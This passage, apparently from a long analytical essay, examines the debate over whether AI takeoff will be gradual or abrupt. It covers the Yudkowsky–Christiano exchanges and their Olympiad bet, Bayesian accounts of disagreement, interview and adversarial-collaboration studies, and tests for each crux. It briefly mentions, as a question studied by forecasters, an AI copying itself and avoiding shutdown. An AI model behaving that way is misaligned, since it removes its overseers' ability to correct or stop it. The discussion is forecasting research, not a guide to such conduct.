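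Yudkowsky answered that if neglected fields can jump, AGI might come from one. Christiano agreed that his view depended on AGI coming from mainstream work that many people were already funding. Evidence from Atari games could not show whether it would. Jern and colleagues connect such cases to an argument by the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine that nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone. When a prediction fails, a person can often keep the hypothesis and reject one of the assumptions tested with it.

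### Predicting the path and predicting the end

Yudkowsky described his story of the future as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Until the end begins, both would forecast next year's AI mostly by extending the current trend. Danenberg (2025) explains in *Bayesian Polarization* that people converge on the truth only if the evidence can distinguish it from every alternative. If two possibilities lead to the same observations, even infinitely many observations won't settle which is true.

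The two stories have slightly different implications for the years before AGI, since Yudkowsky expects more surprises. Suppose a notable jump occurs in 10 percent of years if the discontinuity camp is right and in 5 percent if the continuity camp is right. One jump then favours discontinuity by two to one. A year without a jump favours continuity by only 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to one, so it takes thirteen such years to cancel a single jump. The discontinuity camp can therefore treat smooth progress as weak evidence against its view, but it can't dismiss that evidence entirely while citing AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as support, because if a jump would raise someone's confidence, the absence of one must lower it.

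The same reasoning applies to Ann. Suppose she is 95 percent sure that next year's models will be modest improvements, and that seeing them would raise her confidence in continuity from 80 to 82 percent. Then seeing a jump instead would have to lower it to 42 percent, because her two possible later confidence levels, weighted by their chances, must average to the 80 percent she started with. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that moving apart in a direction one could have predicted is always irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions, which Dorst goes on to reject.

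Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made too few predictions that could prove him wrong. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI or technology, including benchmark scores, investment, translation and self-driving cars. He thought his own view of AGI came from beliefs about the world that should also help him forecast ordinary events. He also thought that if Yudkowsky could not name any subject short of AGI on which he expected to forecast better, people should mostly ignore Yudkowsky's claims that others kept being surprised.

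Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. People could work out from physics that humans would one day be able to send a probe to the Moon, long before anyone could predict what rockets would do five years later. They add that Yudkowsky did propose a test, in which Christiano would publish a long list of specific predictions that he thought followed from smooth progress, and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole. A critic objected that only Christiano would have to be specific, while Yudkowsky would judge him against an unstated standard. The two eventually bet on how soon an AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky won. The result counts against Christiano's sense of how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it does not show that progress was abrupt, because continuous progress can also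 be fast.

The defenders are right that an honest theory needn't predict everything. Someone who drops a marble into a bowl can say where it will come to rest without knowing how it will bounce. They can be confident because they have watched other marbles, and because physicists have tested the theory of gravity in many other ways. The comparison with the Moon shows that Yudkowsky's kind of forecast is legitimate, but nobody has tested a theory of general intelligence like that, so the comparison doesn't give much reason to trust this particular forecast.

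Christiano's view has also been somewhat hard to test. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event that would test it, he was told that the present world was too unlike the one Christiano expected near AGI. Christiano gives little weight to evidence from small markets and neglected problems, and in 2021 he thought that even work on language models was far less crowded than work on transformative AI would be. His view has become easier to test since then, because AI is now one of the largest investments in the world.

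### What MIRI had forecast

People also disagree about what each side originally predicted. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI, and a review of it in 2026 started a long argument online. The reviewer thought Christiano's predictions had been much better. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and AI to speed up research at first by working closely with people. The reviewer complained that Yudkowsky's warnings were about "sufficiently powerful" systems, so no existing system could contradict them. A commenter replied that the gap between the two men's records wasn't huge, and that Christiano had made mistakes too.

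Another commenter remembered objecting, in 2018 or 2019, to the idea that a simple AI would improve itself to superintelligence in days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed. People now said that this had never been their forecast, only a scenario their theory did not rule out. The commenter wasn't sure whether that was true, but said that their own understanding of MIRI's writing would have led them to make bad predictions. Someone else pointed to a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008, which takes no firm position on how fast takeoff will be but stresses the need to be ready for the fastest plausible case.

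Readers can mistake a warning for a forecast. Suppose a writer gives a 20 percent chance to a takeoff lasting days, and writes mostly about that possibility because it would leave the least time to react. Many readers will assume the writer expects it. If it later looks impossible, those readers will think the writer's theory has failed, when the writer has only had to move that 20 percent to other outcomes. MIRI's writing from that period contains enough warnings and enough forecasts for either side to find support in it.

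### How the cruxes support one another

Refuting one argument often does little to change a conclusion that several others support. Suppose someone sees four independent ways a jump could happen and gives each a 40 percent chance. The chance of at least one is then 87 percent (1 − 0.6⁴). Refuting one of them lowers the figure to 78 percent, and refuting a second lowers it to 64 percent. An argument that needs four steps to hold, each 97 percent likely, starts at 89 percent but fails if any step is refuted. Yudkowsky and the continuity camp both rely mostly on separate reasons rather than chains of steps. Hanson, for example, could accept that AI depends on a few large ideas and still expect markets to spread them.

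The cruxes aren't independent, though. What a person believes about a core of general intelligence tends to affect how they see most of the other questions:

| Question | Someone who expects a core may think | Someone who doesn't may think |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the important ideas? | The idea that supplies the core could be worth more than all the rest | Each idea improves a few skills |
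| Which precedent is better? | Humans, the one species that acquired the core | Industries, which improve many parts separately |
| How useful are today's trends? | They measure systems that lack the main ingredient | They measure progress towards AGI itself |
| What do current systems lack? | One important thing | Many things, which developers will add one by one |
| What happens to AI research? | AI could take over nearly all of it at once | AI will take it over piece by piece |

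None of these inferences is necessary. Christiano could accept that a core exists and still expect weak versions of it to come first. But the inferences let people use one belief to defend another. In 2021, when Christiano argued that investors would notice and fund any promising route to AGI, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an investor who wanted to own the fastest animal on Earth. In his analogy, that investor would have bred faster cheetahs ten thousand years ago and ignored humans, who were slow runners. General intelligence made humans faster than cheetahs only once they had enough of it to build cars. By this reasoning, a sensible investor could neglect the winning approach until very late.

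Christiano thought the analogy left out the important question, which was whether an AI short of AGI would already help people build better robots. He expected that it would. Yudkowsky had relied on both his belief in a core and his choice of evolution as the precedent to answer an objection about markets. An opponent who wants to change Yudkowsky's mind about investors may therefore have to change his mind about the core and evolution too.

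Learning how the questions are related can increase disagreement. Danenberg gives an example about politics that applies equally to takeoff. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 62.5 percent chance that intelligence has a core, and the same chance that evolution is the better precedent. He gives a 37.5 percent chance that both claims are true, 12.5 percent that neither is, and 25 percent to each mixed case. Ann reverses the probabilities for "both" and "neither", so she gives each claim a 37.5 percent chance.

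Then somebody convinces them both that the claims are either both true or both false, without hinting at which. This rules out the cases where only one claim is true. Ben thinks "both" is three times as likely as "neither", so he now gives each claim 75 percent, while Ann gives each 25 percent. Learning something true that favoured neither of them has widened the gap between them from 25 points to 50.

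In the simplest case, with two questions and two answers to each, Danenberg finds that this is essentially the only kind of shared evidence that can permanently move people's views further apart on both questions. Long discussions of cruxes often produce this kind of evidence because they show people which of their beliefs belong together. Such a discussion may make a disagreement much clearer but also larger.

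### Two studies of why people disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released from 2018 to 2026, and find where arguments about AI risk diverge. The models broke each guest's opinions about AI into definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values, and filled in premises the speakers had left unsaid. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

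The conclusions conflicted in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. Of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other disagreement, 40 percent were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts, 11 percent about values, and roughly 4 percent about definitions. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 percent.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. One of their root disagreements was whether AI capabilities would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements followed from it. The takeoff question is therefore one source of the wider dispute about AI risk.

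The percentages depend heavily on the models' judgment. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the speakers' disagreements. Most of the speakers had never discussed the subject with each other, and a conversation might have removed some of the contradictions. Still, the main result matches that of an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months. According to Koçak and colleagues, those experts also disagreed more in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes than in their moral views, and they hardly converged.

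That analysis suggests that research could settle much of the dispute, but Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute's main questions may never have scientific answers. They surveyed the history of the debate over whether AGI would transform society, and compared the assumptions of those who think it will with those of skeptics. In their view, the two groups disagree mainly about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether technology will speed up, keep its pace or stagnate. The pace of technology depends on whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks they run into.

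The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the history of technology, even though Modis's research supplied much of the data in one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will level off. Kurzweil says they disagree only about when growth will level off. Until it does, the same data will fit both curves.

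Most people in both takeoff camps expect transformation, so Fisher and Severini's account explains their dispute with outsiders better than their dispute with each other. But the choice of time frame clearly divides the two camps too. METR's main trend starts in 2019, Hanson goes back beyond the first farmers, and Yudkowsky goes back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. No measurement shows which period to learn from.

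Fisher and Severini go too far when they say the debate doesn't revolve around technical questions with scientific answers. Modis once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 percent. Use in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising, which shows the forecast was wrong. Whether research by AI can sustain its own acceleration is also a question with a scientific answer, though nobody can measure this well yet.

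### Misunderstanding, prior belief and missing evidence

Misunderstanding is probably the smallest of the three causes, since many hours of conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021 cleared up several confusions without bringing them much closer. Yudkowsky had to explain, for example, that he did not expect economic growth of 3,000 percent a year. Soares noticed that each side had trouble using the other's way of thinking. Yudkowsky could not see how a believer in gradual progress would explain why Steve Jobs, who could offer almost any salary, never found a successor close to his ability, and Christiano's side could not see how a belief in rare, valuable secrets fitted the many ambitious start-ups that had achieved little.

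Prior belief matters much more, because it determines where people start and how they interpret new results. It also affects how much they trust each other. If Ann learned that an equally well-informed and careful person had reached 20 percent, she should move somewhat towards that figure. Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly didn't move towards each other's views, because each thought the other's method had a poor record.

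Yet people with different priors can't disagree for long when the evidence is strong. If Ann and Ben saw something they correctly agreed was a hundred times more likely under continuity, Ben's credence in continuity would rise from 20 to 96 percent and Ann's to above 99. The largest cause of the disagreement is therefore missing evidence. Some of it exists inside AI companies, whose researchers see results that academics don't, and METR's report on Anthropic shows how quickly opinions can change when a little of it becomes public. The rest doesn't exist yet, because nobody has observed an AI that can do all of AI research, and both camps are still reasoning about the years before there is one.

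## Observations that could move each side

Both camps can say in advance how they would interpret evidence that is not available yet. An observation is most useful when the camps give it very different probabilities, such as 60 percent and 10 percent.

The camps also need to define the event beforehand, because afterwards each can usually interpret it in its own favor. And the result has to come while people can still act on it. Christiano's test based on doublings of world output is clear, and he and Yudkowsky expect opposite results. But if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will learn the result until the world is ending.

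### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they could settle sooner, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. Christiano first thought an AI was well over five years from a gold medal. After reading old problems and checking the medal thresholds, he gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at least once from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, put the chance of gold at 16 percent or higher.

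*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the probability each man gave to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had thought it twice as likely (0.16/0.08 = 2). If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had thought that outcome only slightly more likely than Yudkowsky had (0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1).

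As the last contest approached, Christiano spelled out the terms of the bet on a public prediction market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language and generate many candidates, but it had to choose one to submit and keep to the students' limit of four and a half hours a day. Partial answers earned nothing. A company couldn't enter a hundred systems and report the one that won, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. Even so, the two men had predicted slightly different things. Yudkowsky had said AI would have the ability by the end of 2025, which would allow another attempt in the autumn, and Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10 percent chance.

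In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver didn't count toward the bet, and Christiano had said in advance that it would not change his mind. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Each system solved five of the six problems but missed the last, so neither achieved the result he had given a 4 percent chance, an AI solving the hardest problem.

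Christiano explained in 2022 why even a clear result in automated theorem proving would be weak evidence on the main dispute. Few people had worked on the problem, so it couldn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. It also had little economic value, so it couldn't show whether investors would invest heavily in more important kinds of AI before takeoff. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods, and he admitted that he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

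Yudkowsky's forecast wasn't unusual. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16 percent, and a forecast that high didn't require a theory of abrupt takeoff. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to make the more surprising claim.

Christiano nevertheless wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where engineers put their effort than on the steady growth of machine-learning systems. To be consistent, he should have lowered the figure to about 28 percent if no AI won. According to the second-hand report from 2026, he puts the probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 60 percent. He had said a gold medal would move him in that direction, but much else had happened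 by then. The timing of the medals gives some support to his older view, since silver came a year before gold and two rival companies announced gold within days of each other.

Before the Olympiad came up, Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's picture better than his own, including fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first two either, at least before AI became dangerous. For the third, he suggested terms that would pay out slightly earlier, with Yudkowsky winning if the economy grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano found it unsatisfying that Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the world ended.

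### What researchers said would change their minds

Two people who disagree may have no good test in common, but a larger group might suggest some. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who accepted, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept, so the group doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

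Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student. The split is rough, because Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, then used Claude to sort people into categories for the charts.

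Each group had an explanation for the other's view. A former company researcher said that company staff had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers said that believers tend to leave universities for companies. If people's views depend this much on their colleagues, a milestone may change their minds less than they predict.

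Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or other evidence that would change the person's view. Here are eight of the suggestions, compared with what was publicly known in early December 2026:

| Milestone | Who suggested it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time | Company researcher | Roughly: METR's November results give about one working week |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | Probably: the formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines, though a proof is not a software product |
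| A tenfold speed-up for AI researchers | Non-profit researcher | Unclear: Anthropic's staff guessed 12-fold for themselves, which METR treated as very loose evidence |
| Very advanced systems used only inside companies | Forecaster | Partly: companies have stronger unreleased models, but may intend to release them |
| A new post-training method that works on a model with 30 billion parameters | PhD student | Not in public: two models fell far short in Epoch AI's test of inventing one |
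| Judging research ideas well in an unfamiliar field | Researcher at a large technology company | No: models still choose between research proposals less well than experienced people |
| Similar ability across all subjects | Start-up founder | No |
| Feats that people can't understand even when the AI explains them | Company researcher | No, though specialists found some of the 2026 proofs very strange |

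The first milestone came early. The researcher who suggested it thought five more doublings of time horizons might be enough. At the assumed rate of one doubling every four months, that would have taken until about April 2027.

The milestones that AI has reached mostly involve carrying out work that a computer can check, while those it has missed involve judgment or invention. Skeptics and optimists both predicted roughly this result. Fifteen of the interviewees had drawn a similar distinction between having research ideas and executing them, and many optimists among them also expected ideas to be harder. The PhD student's milestone should distinguish better between the two views. The student thought current language models could not produce ideas that change a whole field, yet expected AI to find significantly better ways of pretraining within one or two years, or by September 2027.

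Field and colleagues interviewed each person once and kept them anonymous, so nobody can tell whether they have since changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many other people revised their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic, while many skeptics remained unconvinced. Most of the revisions concern when AI will take over research, not how abrupt the change will be. Byrnes repeated his main argument almost unchanged in December.

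### The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration

People who disagree can also look for tests together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project at the Forecasting Research Institute. The project dealt with the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and takeoff was only one part of it.

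The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in 2023. The concerned participants were all specialists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts.

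The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

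The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer should narrow the gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5 percent. If other questions were equally good and independent, it would take about 13 of them to halve the disagreement.

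However, a small average change can include a large one. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for somebody who puts the risk at 25 percent. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to about 6 percent. Otherwise, it rises to about 30 percent. Her estimate will probably change little, but the question is well worth asking because the estimate could fall a lot.

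The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power in harmful ways. Neither group expected near-term economic effects, or progress in many of AI's abilities, to change its mind much.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most. Specialists also underestimated it, but by less. Those errors are a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on AI capabilities, but the skeptics in the project had already indicated that faster progress alone would not make them expect a catastrophe.

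Both groups were about 90 percent confident that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics seem to have expected a very long takeoff, or at least a very long delay between AI becoming capable and AI becoming powerful. Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't fully explain that delay, but they found that one of the most informative events for both groups would be a change of mind among their own peers.

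Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably end in agreement either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part, about 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to put in either group.

### Predictions for 2027

Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their November 2026 conversation with Patel by making predictions for 2027. Patel's summary has Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence that year, but in the conversation Kokotajlo gave only slightly better than even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by then. Erdil's forecasts were about Steam games and folding laundry.

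Kokotajlo presumably also expects AI to do the two things Erdil predicts, so those predictions don't distinguish well between their views. If AI still fails at unfamiliar games at the end of 2027, both were too optimistic. If it succeeds and people still direct AI research, events will have followed Erdil's forecast more closely. But Kokotajlo gave that outcome nearly even odds and allows that full automation may come in 2028 or 2029, so he would have little reason to change his mind.

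Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about whether an intelligence explosion will happen before 2029. If Erdil puts the probability at 20 percent and Kokotajlo at 55, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view by 2.75 to one, while its absence would favour Erdil's by about 1.8 to one. An explosion would therefore be the stronger evidence, but it would leave the least time to use it. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming developers don't slow down, so a serious pause would leave his forecast untested.

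Kokotajlo has published checkable predictions before, in the scenario *AI 2027*, whose takeoff spans the year 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would have the takeoff run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. By November, the AI Futures Project thought events were five months ahead of the scenario, judging mainly by how much AI was speeding up research.

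Scoring a scenario like this is good practice, and few other forecasters have done it. But the score measures how fast the world is moving along a predicted path, and a smooth path and one that ends in a jump could both pass through the same points in 2025.

### A test for each crux

Different observations bear on each of the seven cruxes. In the table, "proposed" means a participant suggested the observation, and "inferred" means it follows from what the participants have written.

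| Crux | Observation | Continuity camp expects | Discontinuity camp expects | When, and who could measure it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a jump | World output grows by over 10 percent in a year before it grows by 50 percent in one | Yes | No | Any year, perhaps very late; statistical agencies | Proposed by Christiano |
| One ability or many | Scores in fields that developers deliberately left out of training | Gradual gains from model to model | One model suddenly improves in nearly all of them | Each new model; a developer with outside testers | Inferred |
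| Few insights or many | The gain from each new training method, measured at full scale | Mostly small gains, which rivals soon copy | One method worth tenfold or more puts its owner far ahead | Yearly; developers with an outside auditor | Inferred |
| Evolution or technology | AI revenue before AI can do all AI research | Trillions of dollars a year | Possibly far less | Quarterly; company accounts | Inferred from the 2021 exchange |
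| Trends or mechanisms | A long list of dated predictions based on smooth progress, scored as a whole | Few large misses | More large misses | Yearly; an independent forecasting group | Proposed by Yudkowsky |
| Current systems or new ones | A capable AI of a new kind that needs little computing power | Years of poor versions, starting at companies with many chips | Weak at first, then superhuman within months | Unknown; its builders, using unfamiliar tasks | Inferred, mainly from Byrnes and Greenblatt |
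| Self-accelerating research | Research speed of AI teams on a fixed stock of chips | Divided: Kokotajlo expects acceleration, Erdil mostly doesn't | Yudkowsky expects acceleration; Byrnes makes no clear prediction for language models | From 2027; a developer with an evaluator such as METR | Partly proposed by an interviewee |

AI revenue may soon count against the continuity view. In 2021 Christiano expected the first AI able to take over the world to come from a family of products that already earned trillions of dollars. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow twentyfold from its present annual rate to reach even $1 trillion. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, which Christiano now considers quite possible, his expectation will almost certainly prove wrong, even if capabilities have improved smoothly.

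The non-profit researcher in the interviews suggested measuring directly how much AI speeds up work inside the leading companies. This could produce results fairly soon, but it would show only how useful AI is, not whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next. To test that, a company could give two teams of AI researchers the same chips and the same starting model. One team would keep using that model, while the other would switch to each better version it produced.

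Suppose two teams, one that keeps using the old model and one that uses its own improved models, each take six weeks to double the efficiency of their software. If *r*, the return on research effort, is 2, the next doubling takes the first team about eight and a half weeks and the second a little over four. If *r* is 0.8, it takes them about fourteen weeks and seven weeks. The first team's results show how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, and the second team's show whether better software makes up for it. The self-improvement loop sustains itself only if the second team's doublings keep getting shorter.

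This experiment would miss methods that help only in very large models, and chance variation could easily hide the difference between an *r* of 0.8 and one of 1.2. Its results would also be very valuable to rival companies. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's report for that reason, so a company might run the test and publish only the conclusion.

The prediction that a powerful new kind of AI will appear is harder to test, because nobody knows when that would happen. A year without one is weak evidence against Byrnes, who has set no date. Suppose a small group then publishes a system that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a child, with no human text and only 32 H100 chips. Byrnes would be right that such efficient learning is possible on little hardware, but the continuity camp could still expect years of mediocre versions. How quickly the system then improved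 would matter more. If large companies put hundreds of researchers on it and it was still poor at real work a year later, Byrnes's estimate of at most 30 person-years between an impressive system and superintelligence would look badly wrong. If it passed the best human experts within a few months, the continuity camp would be wrong, and people would have little time to act on that evidence.
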